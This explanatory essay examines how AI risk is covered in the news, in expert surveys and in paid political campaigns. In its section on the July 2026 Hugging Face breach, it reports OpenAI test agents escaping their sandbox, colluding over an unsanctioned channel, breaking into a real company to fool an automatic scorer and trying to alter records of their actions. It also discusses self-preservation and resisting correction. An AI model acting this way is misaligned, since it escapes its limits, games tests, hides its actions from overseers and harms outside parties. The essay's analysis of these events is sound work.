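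In August, the headline of The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) dropped the distinction between reports and incidents, although the article begins by saying that *reports* had risen. It covered an update from the Centre's monitoring project, which recorded more than 300 reported incidents in July, almost double the June figure. The earlier study had counted 319 incidents in the 32 days to 12 March. If the two counts used the same method, June's figure was about half the earlier count, so the numbers had fallen before they rose again.

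METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has a much smaller total. Its catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intention, 25 of which involved both overreach and deception. The two totals are based on different sources and criteria, and neither is an estimate of how often agents misbehave.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI disclosed the breach that month and released a technical report on 26 August, the same day METR published its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents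 did and why.

The agents were working on a set of hacking tasks, some of which were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work in isolation. Roughly 1,200 found an unsanctioned way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to take part in the attack on Hugging Face.

Some earlier accounts made the breach sound much smaller. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reported that 700 agents took part "instead of one or two". The low number may come from confusing models with agents. CyberScoop reported that, according to OpenAI, two models carried out the attack, but one model can run as hundreds of agents at once. Shivam (2026) also recalled the July disclosure as being about one internal model in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate*.

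The Examiner correctly reported the scale of the attack and the agents' purpose, which was to get past the evaluation, but it wrongly said the attack lasted six days. METR says the attack began on 11 July and wound down after many agents' runs ended on the 12th. Six days is closer to the period when the agents were exchanging messages.

The 700 attackers were more than half of the agents that exchanged messages, but at most 3.5% of all the agents launched, if "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000. The smaller percentage does not show that the other agents would have refused to join, because METR's analysis covers only agents that used the message board, and many others may never have found it.

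News reports changed more about the agents' motive. Soon after the July disclosure, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* relayed OpenAI's account that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test. METR later concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that some agents did look for solutions to particular tasks. So the first account was incomplete, and The Decoder had reported what OpenAI believed at the time. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, describes several other updates OpenAI made to its account and argues that such changes are not a failure of reporting as long as they are dated.

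Some later coverage gave the agents a more sinister purpose. In *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread*, a September story on the political reaction, the Los Angeles Times wrote that a swarm of rogue agents "had secretly plotted to escape their virtual sandbox". "Plotted" is partly fair, since the agents assigned work to one another and looked for ways to alter the records of what they had done. But Greenblatt writes that they "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans", and most of the concealment was aimed at the automatic scorer. The Times also presented escape as the agents' goal, but the attack grew out of attempts to cheat on a test. An agent that will break into a company to pass a test is not obviously less dangerous than one that wants to escape, but preventing its behaviour may require different measures, such as removing impossible tasks.

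SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* has a similar problem when it refers to a "secret message board". METR called the board "unsanctioned", which means that nobody had permitted it and leaves open whether the agents were trying to hide it from people. The word "colluded" in the title fits METR's findings well.

The Times left out the conditions of the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that the models ran with reduced safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the main model was an internal prototype that the company did not intend to release. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI had trained it for persistence and for collaboration between agents, which helps explain the coordination. Greenblatt estimates that the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. These details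 limit what the breach can show about the products people use, but the breach was not harmless, since the agents broke into a real company's systems.

Journalists also covered questions that METR had agreed to leave out, including how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew on OpenAI's technical report to show that the company had missed or failed to act on several warning signs. Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) also looked at what OpenAI had still not disclosed. The article covered both the machines and the company's decisions, although words like "rogue" in its headline can direct attention away from those decisions.

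METR's report has weaknesses too. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them extremely long, and relied heavily on AI agents they call "often-unreliable" to analyse them. OpenAI could remove non-public information, though METR writes that it noted every removal important to its conclusions. The findings on motive come largely from the written reasoning of the agents under investigation, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues warn that such text does not always reflect what produced a model's behaviour. METR's account of the motive is therefore an interpretation, though a better supported one than "secretly plotted to escape".

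Semafor's *OpenAI hack shows emergent AI risks* (2026) reported analysts' view that the agents' coordination during the breach "significantly increases the risk" of AI escaping human control. More precisely, the coordination was evidence that the risk may already have been higher than people thought. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* places the breach and other incidents of the summer at Level 2 on its scale for loss of control. It reserves Level 5 for a fundamental breakdown in which corrective measures don't work and harm occurs at scale. On that assessment, the breach was serious but far from a catastrophe, and whether it was a "spectacular omen", as the Times called it, remains unsettled.

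### What a content analysis found

Three cases are too few to show what AI coverage is usually like, and these three attracted attention because they were alarming. In a content analysis, researchers code a large sample of items for the same features. *AI as We Describe It* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a content analysis of items about language models in health. The researchers searched English-language news articles, research press releases, YouTube, TikTok and Reddit from December 2022 to December 2024 for items that contained both a health term and a language-model term. They found 62,783 items, and a filter that used a language model reduced these to 21,773. They measured tone and writing style, coded the information in each item (including any risks and any explanation of how the models work), and assessed how far the item treated the AI as human. They then used statistical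 tests to compare the five channels.

The items were generally positive and became more so over time. Most described isolated cases and paid little attention to wider effects on society. The risks they mentioned mostly concerned inaccurate information, and they rarely explained that language models generate text rather than retrieve it. Posts on TikTok and Reddit paid even less attention to risks than professional outlets did.

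This is the reverse of the exaggeration in the drone story. It may also help explain why so many people think a chatbot looks up its answers in a database, though the study cannot show that. People tend to expect AI to do good in health, so the results may not hold for coverage of extinction or rogue agents. The sample also ends well before the incidents of 2026. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier study of global news on AI risks, which found that coverage leaned towards societal, legal and rights-related risks. Together these findings are a reason to doubt any general claim that the media exaggerate or play down the dangers of AI.

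### Science-fiction imagery and false balance

Skynet, the AI that tries to wipe out humanity in the *Terminator* films, was part of the drone story from the start. Fear of Landing's *Be Nice to Your Drone*, a post on an aviation blog, notes that the Royal Aeronautical Society's heading for Hamilton's talk was "Is Skynet here already?" Editors who used the name therefore did not have to invent the comparison. Pictures can have a similar effect. Shivam's article on the Hugging Face breach carried an image, labelled as AI-generated, of agents connected through a hidden network. The image illustrates the idea of a conspiracy but adds no information about the breach.

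Such imagery may make people expect a machine that hates humanity, although the agents in July were trying to pass a test. It may also make a real problem look like fantasy. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* observes that people in AI policy often regard loss of control as speculative and "closer to science fiction scenarios".

False balance means giving two positions equal weight when the evidence clearly favours one of them. The usual example is a climate change debate between one scientist who accepts that humans are causing it and one who does not, which hides how few scientists hold the second view. OpenAI has confirmed that its agents broke into Hugging Face, so an article that treated whether the breach happened as a matter of opinion would mislead readers. Whether superintelligence would be catastrophic is unsettled, so it is accurate to present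 several views, though the article should still tell readers how common each one is among experts.

Quoting two opposing exaggerations doesn't make a news report accurate. The summary of an article by Bordoloi (2026), in *Research finds AI 'scheming' is increasing*, states that "No AI is scheming, cheating or lying", while Common Dreams claims that chatbots scheme five times as often. A reporter could quote both for balance, but Shaffer Shane and colleagues support neither claim. They think some of their cases do appear to be scheming but find it hard to be sure about any one of them.

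Zhou and colleagues studied the content of AI coverage but did not test how imagery or false balance affects readers. They cite earlier research suggesting that public attitudes to new technology can "mirror the news media's stance". This could happen because people adopt the views they read, or because journalists write for an audience that already holds those views.

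## How errors spread through expert debate

To report how common a view is among experts, a reporter has to decide who counts as an expert and find out what those people think. Both are difficult with AI risk. Specialists often speak about matters outside their specialty, and some reject or endorse arguments they have not studied. People on every side quote the survey results that suit them, and forecasts keep circulating after events have made them outdated.

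### Experts in neighbouring subjects

An estimate of the danger from advanced AI depends on judgements about how capable the systems will become and how soon, whether developers can control them, and how companies and governments will react. No profession covers all of these. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, warn that the researchers they surveyed "are experts in AI research, not AI forecasting" and may know little about the non-technical factors that affect progress.

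*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) quotes a similar argument by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. He says that most AI researchers know one branch of their subject, and that a software developer is not necessarily a cybersecurity expert. He uses the point against sceptics, but it applies equally to people who are worried, including Yampolskiy himself, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* introduces Geoffrey Hinton as a Nobel Prize winner before giving his estimate of a 10% chance that AI will kill all humans, potentially within a decade. Hinton won the prize for work on neural networks, which makes him an authority on how such systems learn, but not on whether governments would react in time to a dangerous one.

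Estimates of AI risk can differ more than tenfold depending on which experts are asked. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Karger and others that asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 0.38% among superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events), 3% among AI experts and 4.75% among specialists in existential risk. Superforecasters have proved their accuracy, though mostly on questions that resolve within a few years. The risk specialists have studied this exact question, but people who already find the danger plausible are more likely to choose that career. Nobody can yet say which group is closest, and a writer who wants a low or high estimate can find experts to cite for it.

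### Arguments that experts have not met

Field's survey is the main attempt to find out whether AI experts know the arguments they are judging. He emailed 1,090 people and got 111 responses. Most of the people he contacted had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. He also wrote to about 100 PhD students, some of his LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey. Respondents rated their familiarity with four terms from machine learning and four from AI safety, then said how much they agreed with nine statements.

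The survey answers formed two clusters. People with the "controllable tool" view tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off if they behave badly, and that claims of catastrophic risk are generally overstated. People with the "uncontrollable agent" view expected sufficiently advanced AI to develop drives towards self-preservation and control. These are tendencies, and many people fit neither cluster. 77% of respondents (78% in the abstract) agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

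One of the four safety terms was instrumental convergence, the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals whatever their main goal is. An AI told to win chess games and an AI told to cut a factory's energy bill would both fail if somebody switched them off, so both would have a reason to avoid being switched off, even though nobody gave them that goal. The argument gives a reason to expect dangerous behaviour without assuming that the machine is hostile or conscious.

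Field writes in his abstract that only 21% of the experts "had heard of" instrumental convergence, but in his detailed results the 21% are those who said they knew the idea well or knew a fair amount about it. Another 16% knew a little, and the remaining 63% had either never heard of it or had only heard of it. So at least 37% had heard of the term, and probably more. Anyone who quotes the abstract will exaggerate how ignorant the experts are.

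People can also know the idea of instrumental convergence without knowing the term. About half of the respondents (51%) agreed that self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AI, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts, although most of them were unfamiliar with the term.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so differences in familiarity account for about 5% of the variation in opinion. Field's conclusion overstates this link by calling it strong. The gap was wider for scalable oversight, which means methods of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Of those who knew it well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can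 always just turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

As with the polls of the public, these correlations don't show that knowledge makes people worry. People who find their first paper on AI safety unconvincing may never read another. Safety researchers know the terms and worry about the risks as part of their job, so they could account for some of the correlation. The average scores Field reports for this group are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven safety researchers answered the questions. The survey's response rate was 10%, and Field acknowledges that people interested in AI safety may have been more likely to take part.

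Field also ran an experiment that tests the idea more directly. Each respondent read one of four randomly assigned passages. Three discussed dangers from technology, including an excerpt by Stuart Russell on AI that pursues the wrong goal, and the fourth was a *Wired* article that did not mention AGI or existential risk. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but too little for Field to conclude that the passages had any effect. If ignorance explained most scepticism, an introduction to the argument might have moved people more. One short passage is a weak test, though, and only 87 people continued the survey after reading it. Field wonders whether his respondents were defensive, but some simply had objections. One complained that the passage extrapolated naively from a graph.

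Unfamiliarity can also mislead people who accept the danger. The safety researchers in Field's study knew less than the other participants about some standard machine-learning methods. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, 55% of respondents to the question said that people's concerns about future AI risks were due to misunderstandings of AI research "to a large extent" or "almost entirely".

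### One survey, many headlines

That 55% comes from a survey that writers on AI risk usually cite for the opposite purpose. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times. In October 2023, it received responses from 2,778 people who had published in at least one of six leading venues. The results could support each of the invented headlines below.

| Result of the 2023 survey | Possible headline |
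|---|---|
| 68% thought good outcomes from human-level AI more likely than bad ones | AI researchers are optimistic |
| 58% gave extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction, at least a 5% chance | Most AI researchers see a risk of catastrophe |
| 55% blamed concerns about AI risk largely or almost entirely on misunderstandings | AI researchers say fears are misinformed |
| 50% chance by 2047 that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | Human-level AI expected within 25 years |
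| 50% chance by 2116 that machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | Humans will keep some jobs for a century |

The first two results are compatible, because a person can expect a good outcome and still fear a terrible one. Among the 68% who were optimistic on balance, 48% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. The last two are harder to reconcile, since an occupation consists of tasks. Grace and colleagues do not know why the dates are 69 years apart, but they think the wording of the questions may be part of the reason. Wording did affect the first date. Researchers asked to name a year for a given probability expected a 50% chance in 17 years, while the answers of those asked to name a probability for a given year implied 34 years.

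The reported figure for extinction risk also depends on which average a writer chooses. In one question, researchers estimated how likely it was that future AI advances would lead to human extinction or to an equally permanent and severe loss of human power. The 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Suppose nine researchers answer 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 15, 30 and 80%. The median is the middle answer, 5%. The mean is their sum divided by nine, about 16%, although six of the nine said 10% or less. If the highest answer were 20% instead of 80%, the mean would fall below 10% and the median would stay at 5%. A writer can accurately report either average, but only the median describes a typical researcher's answer.

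Small changes in wording also matter. The paper's abstract says that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave *at least* a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. A later passage says *greater than* 10%. That cannot be right for the question that produced the 51% figure, because its median answer was exactly 10%, so at most half of the answers could have been higher. Field's summary of the survey repeats "greater than".

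People often shorten the survey question to "extinction". Katja Grace, who leads the survey, concedes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods that this can mislead, since respondents may have had permanent disempowerment in mind, and there is some evidence that literal extinction made up a small part of their estimates.

Grace makes a good case that worried researchers did not inflate the survey's 5% median. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk, and 95% of people who answered any question reached the end. Researchers who had given little or very little thought to smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%. But that agreement may also mean that 5% is a conventional way of saying "unlikely but possible". Karger and others found that one group's extinction estimates fell almost a millionfold when the question came with examples of very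 rare events, such as death by lightning. Grace replies that researchers have seen this effect only once, and that someone who means one in a million would enter 0% or 1%, not 5%.

### Surveys that appeared in 2026

AI Impacts published its fourth survey in September 2026, using answers from December 2024. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, reports that the analysis included 1,580 researchers and that about 10% of those invited replied. On the question about extinction or disempowerment, the median answer rose to 10% and the mean to 18.3%.

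Saying that the median estimate doubled would be accurate but misleading, because a fairly small change in opinion can double it. People like round numbers, so the median tends to jump from 5% to 10% once half of the respondents give at least 10%. In 2023, 47% did so on this question. In the new survey, 51% did so across all three versions of the question. The mean rose by only about two percentage points.

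The survey probably under-represented researchers at the leading AI companies, according to Portfolio, because those companies publish less than they used to. Respondents did not agree on what to do. When asked what speed of AI progress would make them most optimistic, 34% chose faster than the current rate, 34% slower and 29% the current rate. Portfolio mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. This is compatible with a median estimate of 10%, because a person can think catastrophe has a 10% chance and still worry more about something already happening.

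Such numbers can later be mistaken for new evidence. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models, which gave an answer of about 10%. Kauk warns that the answers are not independent judgements and probably echo the models' training data, including published polls of experts. A chatbot asked to check the survey may therefore just repeat its results.

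Another widely quoted study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. It ran three rounds with 272 experts in late 2025. The panel rated 24 kinds of risk and judged 18 of them more than 10% likely to cause catastrophic harm within five years if organisations and governments took no additional AI-specific precautions. Its highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. With practical precautions, the panel still put five risks above 10% and all 24 above 5%.

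"Catastrophic" has a much lower threshold here than in the AI Impacts survey. It includes more than a million deaths, but also financial losses above $100 billion, which a single severe hurricane can cause. NDTV reported the study under its headline about the end of humanity and reduced the results to one "10 per cent chance" of catastrophic harm. The headline exaggerates the harm the panel had in mind, and the single figure understates how many risks the panel thought could cause that harm.

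The 18 estimates can't be combined into one, either, because the risks overlap heavily. An AI-designed weapon, for example, could count under several headings. If the risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be about 85% likely. Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as summaries of expert belief, not measured frequencies, and note that small changes in the definitions could move a risk across the 10% line. The panel also didn't agree on priorities. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that when experts named their three greatest concerns, the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, drew only 26.8%. Anyone planning a consensus message, which tells the public what share of experts agree, would have to choose the claim carefully.

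Two articles on what is probably the same smaller poll give different impressions because they report different categories of answer. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that almost 40% of 103 AI researchers surveyed by the news site Cybernews in October 2026 wanted to slow the most advanced development. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, writes that more than half favoured "slowing or stopping" it. The figures can both be right, since the second would also include researchers who wanted to stop altogether. Playtech.ro also reports that 48.5% expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, which neither headline reflects.

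### Old forecasts and their record

When the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the 2023 survey in October 2025, PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* described it as released "this month". The researchers had made the 2047 forecast two years earlier, and AI Impacts had since collected answers that put the date at 2042. Experts also present old forecasts as newer ones. Field's 2025 paper cites the 2023 survey for a median forecast of 2061, but that figure is from 2016.

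| Year of survey | Year with a 50% chance that machines outperform people at every task |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2047 |
| 2024 | 2042 |

The expected date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, and by 18 years over the next two years. ChatGPT came out between the second and third surveys, and researchers evidently decided their earlier forecasts were too late. The revision doesn't prove those forecasts wrong, though, and the new one could be too early.

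A fairer test compares forecasts with what happened. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of experts and superforecasters. Its 2026 report, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...*, concludes that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Benchmarks are standard tests of AI systems, so the finding is stronger for test performance than for effects on jobs or science, which can lag behind. Some experts did expect faster progress than the median, and Portfolio notes that the heads of the leading AI companies expect much more than the panel's median expert does.

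People have also predicted faster progress than occurred. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an "ultraintelligent" machine would more likely than not be built within the twentieth century. In 1993 the writer Vernor Vinge expected the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Both dates have passed without any machine that clearly fits the description. Good claimed only that his forecast was probable, so one miss doesn't prove his reasoning was bad, but it is a reason for caution about similar reasoning today.

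AI Impacts' surveys contain weaker evidence of the same kind. Researchers surveyed in 2023 gave later dates than those surveyed in 2016 for when AI would master 15 of 18 tasks that appeared in both surveys. This comparison may exaggerate how optimistic the 2016 group was, because the survey kept old tasks even if AI could already do them, and a researcher answering in 2023 could hardly give a date before 2023. A task that AI had mastered on schedule might therefore still seem delayed. The results for truck drivers, surgeons and shop assistants are more convincing, because the later surveys gave later dates than the 2016 survey for all three jobs and machines had plainly not taken them over.

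Some current forecasts should be easier to score. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey from May and June 2026 that asked how likely specific harms, including losses from cybercrime, would be under different speeds of AI progress. Readers still need to know exactly what the panel was asked. *Introducing LEAP*, which announced the same panel, says the average expert gives a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, in which AI compresses years of research into days or weeks. A commenter who had read the underlying report disputes that summary, so it would be unwise to repeat the figure without checking the original question.

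### The dispute over superintelligence in 2026

In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and other researchers supported him. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, who now sees a "meaningful risk" that people will very soon lose control of AI, with catastrophic, irreversible results. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. In SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compares the risk of extinction to a coin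 toss. His estimate comes from a series of interviews whose makers admit that they approached people through their own contacts and that safety staff are over-represented.

These estimates carry little weight without the argument behind them. The strongest version of that argument starts with AI research. AI systems already help improve AI. The Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental program from 2025, can propose and test changes to itself, including ones that make it better at making further changes. If AI systems did nearly all AI research, progress could become too fast for people to check each step. A system with slightly wrong goals would then have a reason to resist correction, because of instrumental convergence, and people might not get a second attempt. OpenAI's agents had already broken into another company in July to cheat on a test, without anyone telling them to.

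The computer scientist Cal Newport argues the opposite in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*. He says that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence or whether one is possible, and that enlarging today's language models won't be nearly enough. He thinks appeals to self-improvement avoid the missing technical details by assuming that future machines will supply them. He attributes the July attack to reckless experiments with a common technology, and says the danger to fear is more "cyber mayhem" of this kind. His title overstates his argument, which leaves open whether superintelligence is possible.

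Some of these claims can be checked now. The July attack is well documented. Programs that modify themselves exist, but *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* notes that these programs do not by themselves show that general intelligence is accelerating in a self-sustaining way. The published evidence on that point favours Newport, though it could change.

His claim that many key innovations are still missing is unsettled. One of his readers objected that models had "completely solved" ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar environments, by September 2026, after the best of them scored below 2% early that year. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported a score of 99.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra using software features that OpenAI had designed. The model scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard set-up. The reader overstated the result, but the improvement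 was still very large and is a reason to doubt confident claims about what language models cannot do. It does not show how many innovations a superintelligent system would require, or whether it would be dangerous.

Another reader defined superintelligence as a machine that never makes mistakes and surpasses people at every problem, then argued from theorems in mathematical logic that it is impossible. Even if the proof is sound, it doesn't refute Christiano's warning, because a system could escape human control while making plenty of mistakes.

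The forecasts of disaster are also unsettled, and some will be harder to test than others. Christiano gave neither a date nor a number. Hubinger gave both, but humanity's survival to 2036 would be consistent with a risk of either 10% or zero. It would be more useful to predict events before any catastrophe on which the two sides disagree, such as how much AI research will proceed without human help by a given year. Some researchers have organised debates to find such disagreements.

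Newport and the people he criticises agree more about policy than about superintelligence. He calls OpenAI's July experiments negligent and wants outside intervention in how the leading companies work. Irving thinks those companies could stop unilaterally.

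## Paid campaigns and disputes over motive

Newport and the researchers he disagrees with all appear to believe what they say about superintelligence. Other people are paid to deliver messages about AI, and critics on each side accuse the other side of arguing for profit.

### Intellectual and politicised scepticism

In 2018 Baum distinguished two kinds of scepticism about superintelligence. Intellectual scepticism aims to understand the question better, while politicised scepticism is doubt that people express in public for another purpose, such as avoiding regulation or protecting a research field's funding. An engineer who tells a conference that language models will never become superintelligent may be trying to find out whether that is right, while a lobbyist may repeat the same claim to a senator to stop a bill, whether or not it is true. Many speakers have both purposes, and outsiders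 can rarely tell which matters more.

Baum's main precedent was the tobacco strategy, which dates from the 1950s debate over smoking and cancer. The tobacco industry tried to persuade officials and the public that the science was unresolved, and argued that governments should not regulate until it was settled. This did not require proving that cigarettes were safe. Other industries later used the strategy on acid rain and global warming.

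The comparison between tobacco and AI is only partly apt. Evidence that smoking causes cancer accumulated until it was false to call the question open, whereas the danger of superintelligence is still unresolved. The AI argument is weak where it concludes that, because the danger is unresolved, nothing should be done about it. Baum points out that the world cannot wait for proof that superintelligence would be catastrophic, since by then it could be too late. He also accepts that the sceptics may be right and that some regulations could do more harm than good.

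He found no sceptics running advertising campaigns in 2018. He saw only hints of politicised doubt, from AI academics protecting their field's reputation and from executives such as Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg, whose company had reasons to resist regulation. But he expected that such a campaign would work well, because the question is hard to resolve and many of the best-placed experts work for companies that regulation would affect.

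By September 2026, AI companies, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to political groups ahead of the US midterm elections, according to *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) by Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for limits on money in politics. The total includes Anthropic's donations to a group that wants stricter rules, so it does not measure scepticism about AI risk. Most of the advertising does not argue about superintelligence.

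### The Build American AI campaign

Leading the Future, launched in August 2025, is a super PAC, a committee that can accept unlimited donations and spend them on political advertising independently of candidates. It opposes regulation that it believes would constrain AI innovation. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) puts its funding at $125 million and lists the donors as OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders, but not OpenAI itself. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported a claimed total of more than $140 million for the super PAC and its affiliates.

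Build American AI is a nonprofit in the same network, and the law does not require it to name its donors. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* found in federal records that Leading the Future had given it $500,000 by the end of 2025. It is unknown whether AI companies or executives also gave it money directly.

The group's influencer campaign had two phases, according to IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*, which summarises an investigation by WIRED. In the first, influencers praised American AI in their usual posts about family routines or productivity. They labelled some of these posts as adverts but did not always make clear who was paying. In the second, the campaign encouraged them to warn that China's progress in AI threatened American jobs, data privacy and national security. Marketing agencies reportedly offered some of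 them thousands of dollars per video. Suggested scripts had them mention the need to stay ahead of China while they cooked or looked after children. Some accepted, including one who filmed herself outdoors in front of an American flag. Others refused because they disliked the focus on China or did not want to make their lifestyle videos political.

In that account, the scripts warned about the United States falling behind China instead of about the dangers of AI. Whether the two countries are really racing is a separate question. The influencers did not claim that AI is safe, but a viewer could conclude that regulation is too risky for the country without having heard any argument about the risks of AI itself.

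Build American AI also says that more than 500,000 people have signed up as "grassroots" advocates. Transformer checked this against advertising data from Google and Meta. By early March 2026, adverts asking people to sign up had received 10 to 12 million views and cost $500,000 to $600,000, or about a dollar per sign-up. Leading the Future's leaders later said the list had close to a million names.

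The adverts asked people to help "beat China" and keep jobs at home by giving their contact details. Some sounded like calls for regulation. One said Congress must act now, and another asked for support for a national standard. Transformer found that the group and its affiliates had never set out in detail what that standard should contain, while a template letter on the group's website asked legislators to clear away "unnecessary regulations". Some people may therefore have signed up hoping for stricter rules. Most of the names on the list probably belong to real people, so "grassroots" is misleading rather than plainly false. But responding to an advert is weak evidence that someone shares the group's aims.

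Build American AI and Leading the Future did not answer Transformer's questions about the campaign. Brad Carson, who co-leads the rival group Public First Action and so has an interest in belittling the list, called it "vaporware". Transformer thinks such a list can be useful even if few people on it ever act. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase created a similar organisation, Stand With Crypto, which helped present the policy demands of a few executives as the wishes of "crypto voters".

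### Tracing the influencers and the adverts

On 16 November 2026, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* reported that more than 80 influencers on X had likely taken money to promote articles that mostly favoured the AI industry. Model Republic belongs to The Midas Project, an advocacy group. Its reporter, Philip Dowdell, began with the links in the influencers' posts. These usually passed through a tracking site before reaching the articles, with a code for the influencer and the campaign so that each influencer's clicks could be counted. Dowdell found over 8,000 posts with such links. Most of the posts had nothing to do with AI, but at least two dozen of the campaigns did.

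Dowdell attributes the tracking site to Urban Legend, an influencer marketing company. In 2021 the site handled links from a domain that WIRED later identified as used by Urban Legend. Many of the links also end in a tag that names Urban Legend as the source of the visit, and none names another company alone. The evidence of payment is less direct. Under the company's terms, as archived in December 2023, influencers would receive fees for results such as clicks. One influencer, who had shared more than a hundred of the links, publicly invited others to sign up and get paid. Dowdell writes "likely" because no payment records support the claim about all 80.

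The investigation presents good evidence that Urban Legend organised the campaigns, but much weaker evidence about who hired it. One post was labelled as an advert and named Build American AI. Several campaigns promoted the interests of the chipmaker Nvidia, but that doesn't establish that Nvidia paid for them. The most common messages attacked Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke" or defended the Trump administration's position on China and AI chips. A network funded by OpenAI's president would have little reason to pay for attacks on OpenAI, so there were probably several clients. Only three of the promoted articles urged caution about AI. Dowdell's method cannot detect influencers who used other links or agencies, so it does not show whether groups that favour regulation also pay influencers.

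Urban Legend declined to comment. Three websites that had published some of the promoted articles did not respond. One of them, Trending Politics, had categorized four of the five it published as sponsored.

Two weeks earlier Koltai, a researcher at the investigative group Bellingcat, had published an analysis of more than 300 online video advertising campaigns for and against candidates in the midterms. She used Google's public archive of political adverts and federal filings on super PACs' income and spending. Leading the Future had passed on about $52 million, including $20 million to Think Big, which targets Democratic voters, and $20 million to American Mission, which targets Republicans. Think Big praised Ben McAdams, a Democrat in Utah, for fighting Donald Trump's MAGA movement, while American Mission praised Chris Gober, a Republican in Texas, as a "MAGA warrior".

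Super PACs funded by Public First Action did much the same, supporting a Republican and a Democrat in Texas with adverts that appealed to opposite views of Trump. None of these adverts mentions AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) had already found in the spring that most adverts from AI super PACs do not explicitly mention it.

Koltai's analysis covers online video, so it provides little evidence about television or post, and an archive of adverts cannot show whether they persuaded anyone. The analysis does show why "misinformation about AI" is the wrong description for most of this spending. An advert that never mentions AI cannot give viewers a false belief about its risks, though it does hide from them that somebody bought it because of a dispute over AI regulation.

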